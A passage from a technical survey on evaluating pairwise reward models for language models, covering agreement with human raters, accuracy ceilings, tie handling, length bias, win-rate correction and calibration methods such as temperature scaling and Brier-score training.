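| Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 64.0 |

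Ordinary reinforcement learning added 1 to 2 points in three of the four cases and slightly more in the other. ConsistRM added another 2.3 points for the larger model, but it scored a point lower than ordinary reinforcement learning when Liang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B. ReflectRM helped only the smaller model. The two studies' scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B also differ by 3.2 points, more than either method added to ordinary reinforcement learning.

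## Measuring agreement with human raters

To test a comparator against people, a developer runs it on pairs that human raters have already judged and calculates how often its choices match theirs. The agreement rate depends on who the raters were, how many judged each pair and how the developer handled ties, so 70% on one test set can be a better result than 85% on another.

### Which test sets contain human preferences

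Many benchmarks for reward models contain no human preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing benchmarks by what a high score means. On RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), it means the model found the correct or intended answer. On RMB and the human part of PPE, it means the model agreed with people or with another language model. JudgeBench also tests correctness.

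RewardBench 2 tests correctness, using 1,865 requests in six domains. For most requests, the model has to find the one good response among four. In the factuality domain, a response counts as accurate if two language models independently label it accurate. Programs check whether responses follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. The largest domain tests whether responses stay on topic. Its bad responses are answers to a version of the request that a language model altered slightly. People checked every maths and safety item by hand, but against an answer or a rubric rather than by voting for the response they liked. Malik and colleagues chose such labels because they consider preferences too subjective a target.

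The best-known sources of human preference data are MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed two more, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for which they obtained every rater's individual judgment.

| Test set | Raters | Ties | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Allowed | 81% without ties, 63% with them |
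| Chatbot Arena, including PPE's human part | Website visitors, one per pair | Allowed | Unknown |
| MultiPref | Four per pair | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five per pair | Equal scores count as a tie | Weighted kappa 0.389 |

A Chatbot Arena vote comes from the visitor who wrote the request. That person knows best what they wanted, but each pair gets only one vote, so nobody can tell how often a second person would have agreed. HelpSteer2's raters gave each response its own score from 1 to 5, so a preference between two responses is the difference between their scores. The usual release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, which makes its raters seem to agree more than they did. Its successor, HelpSteer3, adds the raters' written reasons.

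Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. It is 0 for raters who agree no more often than chance and 1 for raters who always agree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, so if chance agreement is 50%, their kappa is 0.45. The figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from a weighted version that counts a disagreement as worse the further apart the two ratings are. They do not convert into percentages, but both are low.

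### The accuracy ceiling

When raters disagree, no comparator can match all of them. Suppose that a share $v$ of raters prefers the more popular response in a pair. A perfect predictor of the majority always picks that response, so it matches a randomly chosen rater with probability $v$. Two randomly chosen raters match each other with probability

$$v^2 + (1-v)^2.$$

If 70% of raters prefer response A, a perfect predictor always picks A and matches a random rater 70% of the time, while two random raters agree only 58% of the time. A comparator that scores 65% on such pairs agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, though it is still 5 points below the maximum. It has learned something about average taste, while each rater expresses their own, so its higher agreement doesn't show that it judges better than they do.

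Real test sets mix clear pairs with divided ones, and the raters' average agreement $a$ then gives only a range for the ceiling:

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling is at its lower limit if raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and at its upper limit if they split in the same proportion on every pair. The range is 73% to 84% for the InstructGPT contractors and 81% to 89% for MT-Bench without ties. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench became famous in 2023 because it exceeded the 81% agreement between people. It lies in the middle of the MT-Bench range, where a good predictor of the majority would be expected to fall.

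The ceiling also rises with the number of votes behind each label. With $v$ at 0.7, a perfect predictor matches a single vote 70% of the time, the majority of three votes 78% of the time and the majority of five 84% of the time. The same predictor agrees more often because a label based on more votes is less likely to differ by chance from what most raters prefer.

Majority labels can inflate the human score that a developer uses for comparison, because a rater's own vote may count towards the majority. In this example, an average rater matches a majority of three that includes their own vote 79% of the time, one point more than the perfect predictor. Against the majority of three other people, the figure drops to 61%. A fair test therefore leaves out the rater's own vote and scores both the rater and the comparator against the same remaining votes.

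### What dropping ties and split votes does

A comparator's agreement with human raters depends on how ties are counted. Suppose raters declare 30 ties in 100 pairs, and a comparator that never declares a tie picks the human winner in 60 of the other 70. Its agreement is 60% if every tie counts as a miss, 75% if a tie counts as half right, and 86% if the developer drops the ties. On MT-Bench, dropping ties raised GPT-4's agreement with human votes from 66% to 85%, and the agreement between people rose by almost as much. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its rule for ties, and the human agreement figure it is compared with must use the same rule.

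Dropping pairs with close votes has a similar effect, but it also hides differences between comparators. Suppose voters split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs in a test set and 60 to 40 on the other half. A comparator that always picks the majority's choice matches 75% of single votes. One that does so on the clear half but guesses at random on the close half matches 70%. On the clear half alone, both score 90%.

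Wang, Zhang and Choi measured their MT-Bench accuracies, such as 87.3% for GPT-4o, on pairs whose voters were unanimous. Such pairs suit the researchers' aim of comparing prompts and ways to read a verdict, but the accuracies are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o predicts an ordinary vote.

Malik and colleagues test ties directly with a small set of requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where red and green are equally good answers. A reward model does well on this set if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A comparator that outputs only A or B cannot indicate a tie between red and green, although its preference probability, averaged over both orders of the answers, could.

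### How well current models match human votes

The following scores from 2025 and 2026 are all percentages of agreement with human labels. Most appeared above among the training results.

| Human labels | Model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | Scalar reward model, 27B | 68.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | ConsistRM comparator, 8B | 67.7 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | J1 comparator, 70B | 66.3 |
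| Chatbot Arena votes | ReflectRM comparator, 4B | 64.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a rubric, untrained | 71.4 |
| PandaLM Test | RRM comparator, 32B | 78.8 |

Scores are comparable only when they are measured on the same labels, and on Chatbot Arena votes the comparators do not beat the scalar model. Researchers who introduce a comparator have little reason to test it against the strongest scalar model, so the scalar design may well be further ahead than the table suggests. The highest accuracy a model could reach on these votes is unknown. If Chatbot Arena visitors agreed with one another as often as the InstructGPT contractors did, the scalar model would be between 4 and 15 points below that maximum.

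The two designs compare differently on tests of correctness. On RewardBench 2, the best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% and the best generative model averaged 82.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher than the Skywork model at maths (89.8% against 77.6%) and much lower at spotting off-topic answers (80.5% against 98.4%). The generative models either picked the best of four responses or rated them one at a time, so these scores do not measure pairwise comparison.

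A small difference in agreement may be due to sampling error if the test set is small. At around 68% agreement, sampling error is about 1 point either way with 10,000 pairs, 3 points with 1,000 and 9 points with 100. Many published comparators differ by less than 3 points.

### Why raters disagree

Standard training treats dissenting votes as noise, which would mean that developers could ignore the minority and find the true preference by collecting more votes. Zhang and colleagues examined whether this is true. They called a pair diverging if its raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

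The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out what the raters had disagreed about. They developed ten categories from 100 diverging pairs in each data set, and three of them labelled 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
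| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discussed the question in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Another user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described what such a server does, while the other displayed a server's command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and a third or fourth vote would not show that either is wrong.

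The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the raters. The three researchers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. But errors in the responses, the cause closest to noise, appear in at most a quarter of the pairs. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in what people want.

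The reward models in the study largely missed these differences. One was trained on HelpSteer2 to predict the combined score of each response. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when the raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points when most of them saw a tie. When some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34 points, much closer to the gap for a clear win than for a tie. Zhang and colleagues also found that language models used as judges consistently pick a winner when people disagree. This disadvantages a policy that asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request or declines an unsafe one, even though many raters would approve.

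If unclear requests cause some of the disagreement, stating the user's preference in the request should remove that part. The benchmark *RMGAP* follows this idea. For each task, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four versions of the request, each suited to one response. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery is matched with a terse, formal definition, while a request from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers is matched with a long, casual explanation.

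The best of 24 reward models, a scalar model, chose the intended response in only 70% of pairs, even with the preference stated explicitly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small generative model, reached 66.8% in its best set-up and 43.8% when it graded responses one at a time. Human disagreement cannot easily explain these errors, because each request is supposed to have one suitable response. However, models wrote and filtered the material, and people inspected a random 20% of it rather than voting on each pair, so readers might agree with the reward model in some of the cases counted as errors.

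### Length and style

On average, people prefer longer responses, although Zhang and colleagues stress that individuals often disagree about length. A comparator trained on human labels will learn this average preference, as it should if its task is to predict votes. The problem arises when the comparator favors length more than the raters do, which overall agreement does not distinguish from matching their preference.

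Suppose that raters preferred the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs. A comparator agrees with them on 54 of those 60 pairs, but on only 25 of the 40 where they preferred the shorter response. Its overall agreement is 79%, but its error rate is 38% where raters preferred the shorter response and 10% where they preferred the longer one. It chooses the longer response 69 times, 9 more than the raters did. A developer can make the same comparison for bullet points, headings or an enthusiastic tone, with no labels beyond the votes already in the test set.

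In this example, a rule that always picks the longer response would reach 60% agreement. This baseline should accompany any agreement score, because a comparator that scores 64% may have learned little more than to prefer longer responses.

This check assumes that length affects votes in the same way for every type of request. It may not, since a user who wants a quick recipe and a user who wants an essay will accept different amounts of text. Breaking the results down by type of request helps if there are enough pairs. RM-Bench instead varies the style of responses that differ in a small point of content. This can show when style leads a comparator to the wrong choice, but because the labels are based on correctness, it cannot show how much the raters themselves would reward style.

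### Close pairs

High agreement on easy pairs can hide poor performance on close ones. This matters in a training run, where a comparator mostly compares close pairs because the responses come from the same policy. The simplest remedy is to report agreement separately for pairs with unanimous, lopsided and nearly even rater votes, along with the highest agreement achievable for each group.

When raters find two responses nearly equal, there is little preference to predict, so the main risk is false confidence. Zhang and colleagues ran the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 on MultiPref. The model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 when the raters agreed on a winner, and still gave it 0.76 when most of them called the pair a tie.

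Changing which pairs go into a test can also overturn a ranking of models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models that output scores. For every two models, it selected from a large pool the ten pairs of responses on which they disagreed most, 450 pairs in total, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to choose the better response in each. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that did so well on RewardBench 2, came last and agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its pairs.

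That figure means that the model usually lost its disputes, not that it does worse than chance on ordinary pairs. The ten models' rates average 50% because two models take opposite sides on each selected pair. A single language model also settled every dispute, and its judgments may resemble those of some reward models more than others. With human votes on the disputed pairs, the method would be an efficient way to choose between two comparators, because pairs on which both agree cannot show which is better.

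### Expert subjects

In some subjects, even specialists struggle to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each of the 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers from different discussion pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some disagreed about how well a technique would work, and some had misread the text. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only revised judgments made with strong confidence. It reached 83% when they also required a gap of at least 2 points between the scores, though only 19 comparisons remained. For proposals that answered different questions, the same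 minimum gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs that passed these filters, with an estimated human accuracy of 77%. This figure measures how well researchers agree on clear cases. Without the filters, there would have been almost no agreement for a model to predict. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues estimated accuracy by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who provided the label, and left out ties. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, researchers agreed 83% of the time.

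The 19 models in the study scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, there would still have been a roughly 35% chance of at least one doing that well. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence of a real ability. No other model improved in this way in both formats of the test, comparing two proposals and scoring one at a time.

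The models made some of their errors because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The rubric given to both the researchers and the models included an instruction not to focus on this, but the models did not follow it. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question, well below chance. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Part of the gap between model and human accuracy therefore comes from the models applying a different standard, which may be easier to fix than a lack of judgment.

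A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models could do their best. The researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote few tokens and could not search the web. The models also could not confer before scoring, as the researchers could. These are fair points about the absolute numbers. More time might raise both figures, or it might only make the researchers more certain of views they already disagree about.

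Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents. A developer who wants a comparator for expert work therefore cannot rely on general benchmarks and has to collect expert votes on the kind of pairs it will judge.

### Correcting a reported win rate

Developers often use a comparator to estimate a win rate, the share of pairs in which people would prefer a new policy's response to an older one's. A comparator that makes mistakes will give the wrong win rate, however many pairs it compares. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that goes back to a 1978 formula for imperfect medical tests. The paper presents it for judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect, but the algebra is the same for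 wins and losses.

Let $\theta$ be the true win rate according to people. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the comparator reports a win when people see one, and $q_0$ the probability that it reports a loss when people see a loss. The expected win rate in the comparator's report is then

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta),$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

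Suppose the comparator correctly labels 90% of the new policy's wins and 70% of its losses, perhaps because the new policy writes longer responses. If it reports a win rate of 60%, the corrected estimate is $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6$, or 50%, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the comparator's errors. With these error rates, a policy that loses every comparison would have a reported win rate of 30%, and a true gain of 10 points would show up as 6.

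The developer has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from pairs that people have also judged, which adds uncertainty to the corrected win rate. With 1,000 comparator verdicts, the raw win rate of 60% has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. If the error rates come from 100 human-judged wins and 100 human-judged losses, the interval around the corrected 50% is about ±10 points. Three quarters of that variance comes from the human-labelled pairs, so running the comparator on more pairs would narrow the interval only slightly.

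Lee and colleagues narrow the interval by choosing which pairs to label. The developer first labels a small pilot of about ten wins and ten losses to get rough error rates, then allocates the remaining labels to reduce the uncertainty most. If the true win rate in the example were 10%, the best division would be about 14 losses for every win, because the uncertainty about $q_0$ would then matter far more. The developer can only aim for this ratio, since a pair's human label is unknown until it is collected.

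The correction still works if the new policy wins more often on the test pairs than on the labelled ones. It fails if the error rates change, which is likely when the pairs become closer or one policy changes its style. Suppose the true win rate is 70%, and the comparator now correctly labels only 80% of wins and 60% of losses. The measured win rate will be 68%, and correcting it with the old error rates will give 63%, which is further from the truth. Lee and colleagues also assume that human raters don't disagree or that some rule has resolved their disagreements. A developer with single votes can use each vote as the label. $\theta$ is then an average vote share, and the error rates include the raters' disagreements.

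Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating error rates. It takes the comparator's average over all pairs and adds its average error on the pairs that people judged. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big),$$

where $f$ is the comparator's output, $Y_i$ is the human label, $N$ is the large number of unlabelled pairs and $n$ is the small number of labelled ones. If the comparator reports 60% wins over 10,000 pairs, and on 200 labelled pairs it reports 62% where people report 51%, the estimate is 60 − 11, or 49%. The output can be a preference probability instead of a letter, and the label can be a vote share. However, the labelled pairs must be a random sample of the same kind of pairs as the unlabelled ones.

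A tuned version multiplies the comparator's contribution by a weight, so a poor comparator counts for less. The table compares the methods for the comparator that correctly classifies 90% of wins and 70% of losses. The true win rate is 50%, and there are 200 randomly chosen labelled pairs and unlimited comparator verdicts.

| Method | Estimate on average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator alone | 60% | Almost zero width, but in the wrong place |
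| Human votes alone | 50% | ± 6.9 points |
| Correction for error rates | 50% | ± 8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ± 6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 50% | ± 5.5 points |

This comparator agrees with people on 80% of pairs, but at best it makes 200 human labels as informative as 320. Vadlamani and colleagues try to get more information from the labels by also using them to adapt the predictor to the data at hand. They split the labels into parts and check each adapted predictor only on labels not used to adapt it, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

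The correction for error rates does worse here than simply counting the human votes. However, a developer can reuse the error rates for later versions of a policy without collecting new labels, as long as a fresh sample of votes shows that the rates still hold.

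## Checking and correcting calibration

A comparator is calibrated if its preference probabilities match the votes of human raters. Take all the pairs on which it gives response 1 a probability of about 0.8. If about 80% of the raters' votes on those pairs go to response 1, the comparator is calibrated at 0.8, and it is calibrated overall if the same holds at every other value. In symbols,

$$E[\,Y \mid p = c\,] = c \quad \text{for every } c,$$

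where $p$ is the comparator's preference probability and $Y$ is 1 if a randomly chosen rater prefers response 1 and 0 otherwise.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A comparator that gives 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the responses come in random order, but its output is useless. A comparator that agrees with 75% of votes is useful, but it is badly calibrated if it gives its choice a probability of 0.99 every time. Replacing every 0.99 with 0.75 would calibrate it without changing its verdicts.

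The definition of calibration only concerns averages, so a calibrated comparator may still fail to distinguish pairs on which raters have opposite preferences. Among pairs given a probability of 0.5, the raters may be evenly split on every pair, or 90% of them may prefer response 1 on half of the pairs and response 2 on the other half. The average vote share for response 1 is 50% in both cases.

### The reliability table

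The usual check is to sort pairs into bins by preference probability, then compare each bin's average probability with how often response 1 won in that bin. Landesberg did this on 490 pairs, both for probabilities that a judge stated in words and for the token probabilities of its verdict letters.

| Bin | Stated in words, average | Response 1 won | Token probability, average | Response 1 won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
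| 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The token probabilities were far too extreme. In the bin where they averaged 0.98, response 1 won only 61% of the time. Across the five bins, the mean gap between predicted probability and actual win rate was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for probabilities stated in words. According to Landesberg, a model asked for just a letter gives its choice a very high probability even when the choice is wrong, while asking for a probability makes it take uncertainty into account.

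These means weight every bin equally, however few pairs it holds. Most token probabilities lay below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the middle bins are probably small, and small bins can show large gaps by chance. With ten pairs in a bin, a perfectly calibrated comparator would show an average gap of about 0.1. The token probabilities would still look poorly calibrated if the bins were weighted by size, because the gaps in the two extreme bins are roughly 0.3 and 0.4.

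A bigger problem is that the stored reference scores that decide each winner appear to come from GPT-5. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used GPT-5 to label responses to 4,961 Chatbot Arena requests, and the later paper seems to reuse that data. GPT-5 is also the main judge in the later paper, so the test may largely compare the model with itself. The figures of 0.12 and 0.27 therefore do not measure calibration against people, though the token probabilities may well be too extreme for predicting human votes as well.

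### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a reliability table in one number and weights each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big|,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of pairs in bin $k$, $N$ is the total, and confidence is the probability the comparator gives to the response it favours. Suppose a comparator has a confidence of 0.95 on 60 pairs and matches the rater's vote on 45 of them, or 75%. On another 40 pairs it has a confidence of 0.60 and matches the vote on 24, or 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12.

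This comparator is right on 69 of the 100 pairs, so it could reduce its ECE to zero by reporting a confidence of 0.69 on every pair. But its confidence would then no longer indicate which pairs are clearer. ECE should therefore be reported with a metric that also rewards distinguishing clear pairs from close ones.

The Brier score does this. It is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the rater voted for response 1 and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. In the example, the overconfident comparator scores 0.233, and one that always gives 0.69 scores 0.214. A comparator that gives 0.75 to the first group and 0.60 to the second scores 0.209.

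To see why the score favours honest probabilities, suppose that a share $v$ of raters prefers response 1. The expected score for stating $p$ is

$$v(1-p)^2 + (1-v)p^2 = (p - v)^2 + v(1-v).$$

The last term depends only on how divided the raters are. The comparator can influence only $(p-v)^2$, which is smallest when $p$ equals the true vote share. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Single votes can therefore serve as labels, because a comparator that minimises its average score will learn the vote share without being given it.

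Another strictly proper rule is log loss, which is $-\log p$ if the rater chose response 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ otherwise. Absolute error is not proper. The table shows the expected values of all three when 75% of raters prefer response 1.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| 0.95 | 0.228 | 0.79 | 0.275 |
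| 0.999 | 0.249 | 1.73 | 0.251 |

A near-certain prediction gets about as bad a Brier score as a 50% prediction, and a much worse log loss. Absolute error is lowest at the most extreme probability, so a comparator trained to minimize it would learn to exaggerate its confidence. The best possible Brier score here is 0.188 rather than 0 because the raters disagree, so scores from data sets with different amounts of disagreement are not comparable.

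The choice of label matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer response 1 on every pair in a test set, and that a comparator gives response 1 a probability of 0.70 each time. If the labels are majorities of ten votes, with ties left out, response 1 wins about 95% of the pairs. The ECE is then 0.25, even though the comparator predicts the vote share perfectly. Using single votes or vote shares as labels avoids this problem.

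### Temperature scaling

Suppose a comparator gives its choice a probability of 0.95 on 100 pairs, and raters side with it on 75. The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant $T$:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.75 are 1.10, so a $T$ of about 2.7 turns 0.95 into 0.75. The same $T$ turns 0.99 into 0.85 and 0.80 into 0.63, and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

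A hundred votes give only a rough estimate of $T$. The 95% interval around 75% agreement is about 66% to 84%, which puts $T$ between 1.8 and 4.3. With 1,000 votes, the range for $T$ would be about 2.4 to 3.1. In practice, a developer chooses the $T$ that minimises log loss over labelled pairs at all levels of confidence, then checks it on other labelled pairs.

One constant cannot correct every kind of error. If the comparator is overconfident at 0.95 but correct at 0.60, temperature scaling will improve one and spoil the other. Nor can it correct order bias, because it treats both positions alike. Platt scaling adds a second constant:

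$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

The constant $b$ can offset a general bias towards the response shown first. If the developer has already averaged over both orders, $b$ should be zero, since otherwise the result would depend on which response is numbered 1. Isotonic regression is more flexible still because it can fit any curve that never falls as $p$ rises, but it needs more labels to do so reliably.

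None of these corrections adds information about which response is better. Temperature scaling leaves every verdict unchanged, because probabilities above 0.5 stay above 0.5. Landesberg applied isotonic regression to the scores of five judges that rated responses separately. Their overall correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible best-of-n gain they achieved fell by only 0.3 points. A version that also used response length could reorder responses. It raised that share by 2.6 points, mainly by breaking ties, but made the judges worse at picking the better of two responses.

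### Training a comparator to predict vote shares

A developer can instead train the comparator to state calibrated probabilities. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tried two methods, each with a budget of 50,000 votes. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 requests with ten votes each, and the comparator learned to write the vote share as a number. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 requests with one vote each. The comparator wrote a probability $p$ and received the reward

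$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2,$$

or 0 if the script could not read a number. A second version used log loss as the reward.

The Brier reward is highest on average when the comparator states the true vote share, whereas the +1/−1 reward for a correct verdict is highest on average when it always chooses the majority's favourite. When 75% of raters prefer response 1, stating 0.75 gives an average Brier reward of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for stating 1. The Brier reward also penalises variation between traces, so an ideal comparator would state the same vote share in every trace for a given pair.

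The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 test requests with ten votes each. Squared error measures the distance from the vote shares. Agreement and ECE use majority labels. The last column gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped.

| Method | Squared error | Agreement | ECE | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
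| Stated probability, no reasoning | 0.126 | 77.7% | 0.118 | 73.0% |
| Stated probability after reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 | 80.9% |
| Share of 30 samples | 0.122 | 79.2% | 0.137 | – |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 79.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 79.6% |
| Fine-tuning on vote shares | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 83.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 89.3% |
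| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 | 87.8% |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward came closest to the vote shares and was clearly the most accurate. Temperature scaling fits only one constant, but it achieved about four fifths as much reduction in squared error over raw token probabilities, and it beat fine-tuning on 5,000 vote shares. It also had a slightly lower ECE than the Brier-trained model, 0.0827 against 0.0879. This may be because ECE was measured against majority labels, which make a model that correctly predicts a 70% vote share look underconfident.

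Training helped more with Qwen-2.5-7B, a weaker starting model. The squared error was 0.178 for its token probabilities, 0.117 after temperature scaling and 0.089 after reinforcement learning with the Brier reward. Reinforcement learning also gave the lowest ECE of the three, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped rose from 65% to 90%.

These results only partly support Landesberg's advice to ask for a probability in words. For both models, stated probabilities were closer than token probabilities to the vote shares when the model reasoned first, but further from them when it didn't.

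Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of single votes to the larger variety of requests. In a further experiment that supports this, Qwen-2.5-7B did worse when trained with the Brier reward on the 5,000 requests with ten votes each than on 50,000 requests with one vote each. This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should ask one person about each of many pairs, though they would still need a smaller set with several votes per pair to check the result.

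Even the best model's predictions were far from the vote shares. Its squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Chance variation in ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of that error.

GRPO, which Li and colleagues used for training, may itself be an obstacle to calibration. Suppose that 75% of raters prefer response 1, and two traces state probabilities of 0.70 and 0.80 for that preference. Both are off by 0.05, so training should favour neither. If the sampled vote is for response 1, the rewards are 0.91 and 0.96. If it is for response 2, they are 0.51 and 0.36. Subtracting the group mean gives the 0.80 trace an advantage of +0.025 in the first case and −0.075 in the second, which averages to zero over many votes. But standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which turns these advantages into +1 and −1. The average is then +0.5 in favour of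 0.80, and training keeps favouring higher stated probabilities until they reach 1.

The division therefore removes the property that makes the Brier score useful with single votes. A developer can avoid this by dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, or by using vote shares as labels. Li and colleagues do not specify how they computed advantages, so it is unclear whether the division affected their results.

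### How much of this evidence comes from people

The votes in those experiments came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and not from people. The model played randomly chosen personas, such as a safety advocate, a creative critic or a "champion of concision". An "everyday user" persona had four times the weight of each of the six others. The vote shares therefore measure how one model's judgment varies with its instructions, and people may disagree more, less or about different things.

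The main human evidence comes from the PandaLM test set, which has about 1,000 pairs, each judged by three human raters. The Brier-trained Gemma model agreed with the majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This is good accuracy for a small model, but agreement with the majority does not measure calibration. The 7-billion-parameter RRM comparator, which was rewarded only for naming the right winner, reached a similar 72.9%, although the two studies may have handled ties differently.

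Li and colleagues also predicted how often people would prefer Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 on 900 Chatbot Arena requests. People preferred Gemma 1.0 in 43.4% of cases, and the closest of their models predicted 36.6%. Even a match would have been weak evidence of calibration, because errors on individual pairs can cancel out in an average.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) trained a comparator on the average of human votes. Its data set covers AI agents that write messages for a user and may reveal private details. It has 1,350 pairs of responses and 3,516 judgments from 599 people, and two raters agreed on the better response 78% of the time. Each vote counts as +2 or −2 for a clear preference, +1 or −1 for a slight one and 0 for a tie. The comparator predicts a score on this scale, and its reward is higher the closer the score is to the raters' mean. It also predicts whether each response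 leaks private information.

Training raised the accuracy of three small models from 43–52% to 77–83% on 200 held-out pairs, with ties as a third possible verdict. So averaged human judgments work as a training target, even with a median of only two raters per training pair. However, the paper reports only accuracy, not calibration error.

The mean score also differs from a vote share, because a mean of 1 can come from raters who all slightly prefer one response or from an even mix of clear preferences and ties. A reward based on absolute distance, like NVIDIA's, would pull predictions towards the median label instead of the mean. To get preference probabilities from such a comparator, a developer would have to fit a curve from its scores to vote shares.

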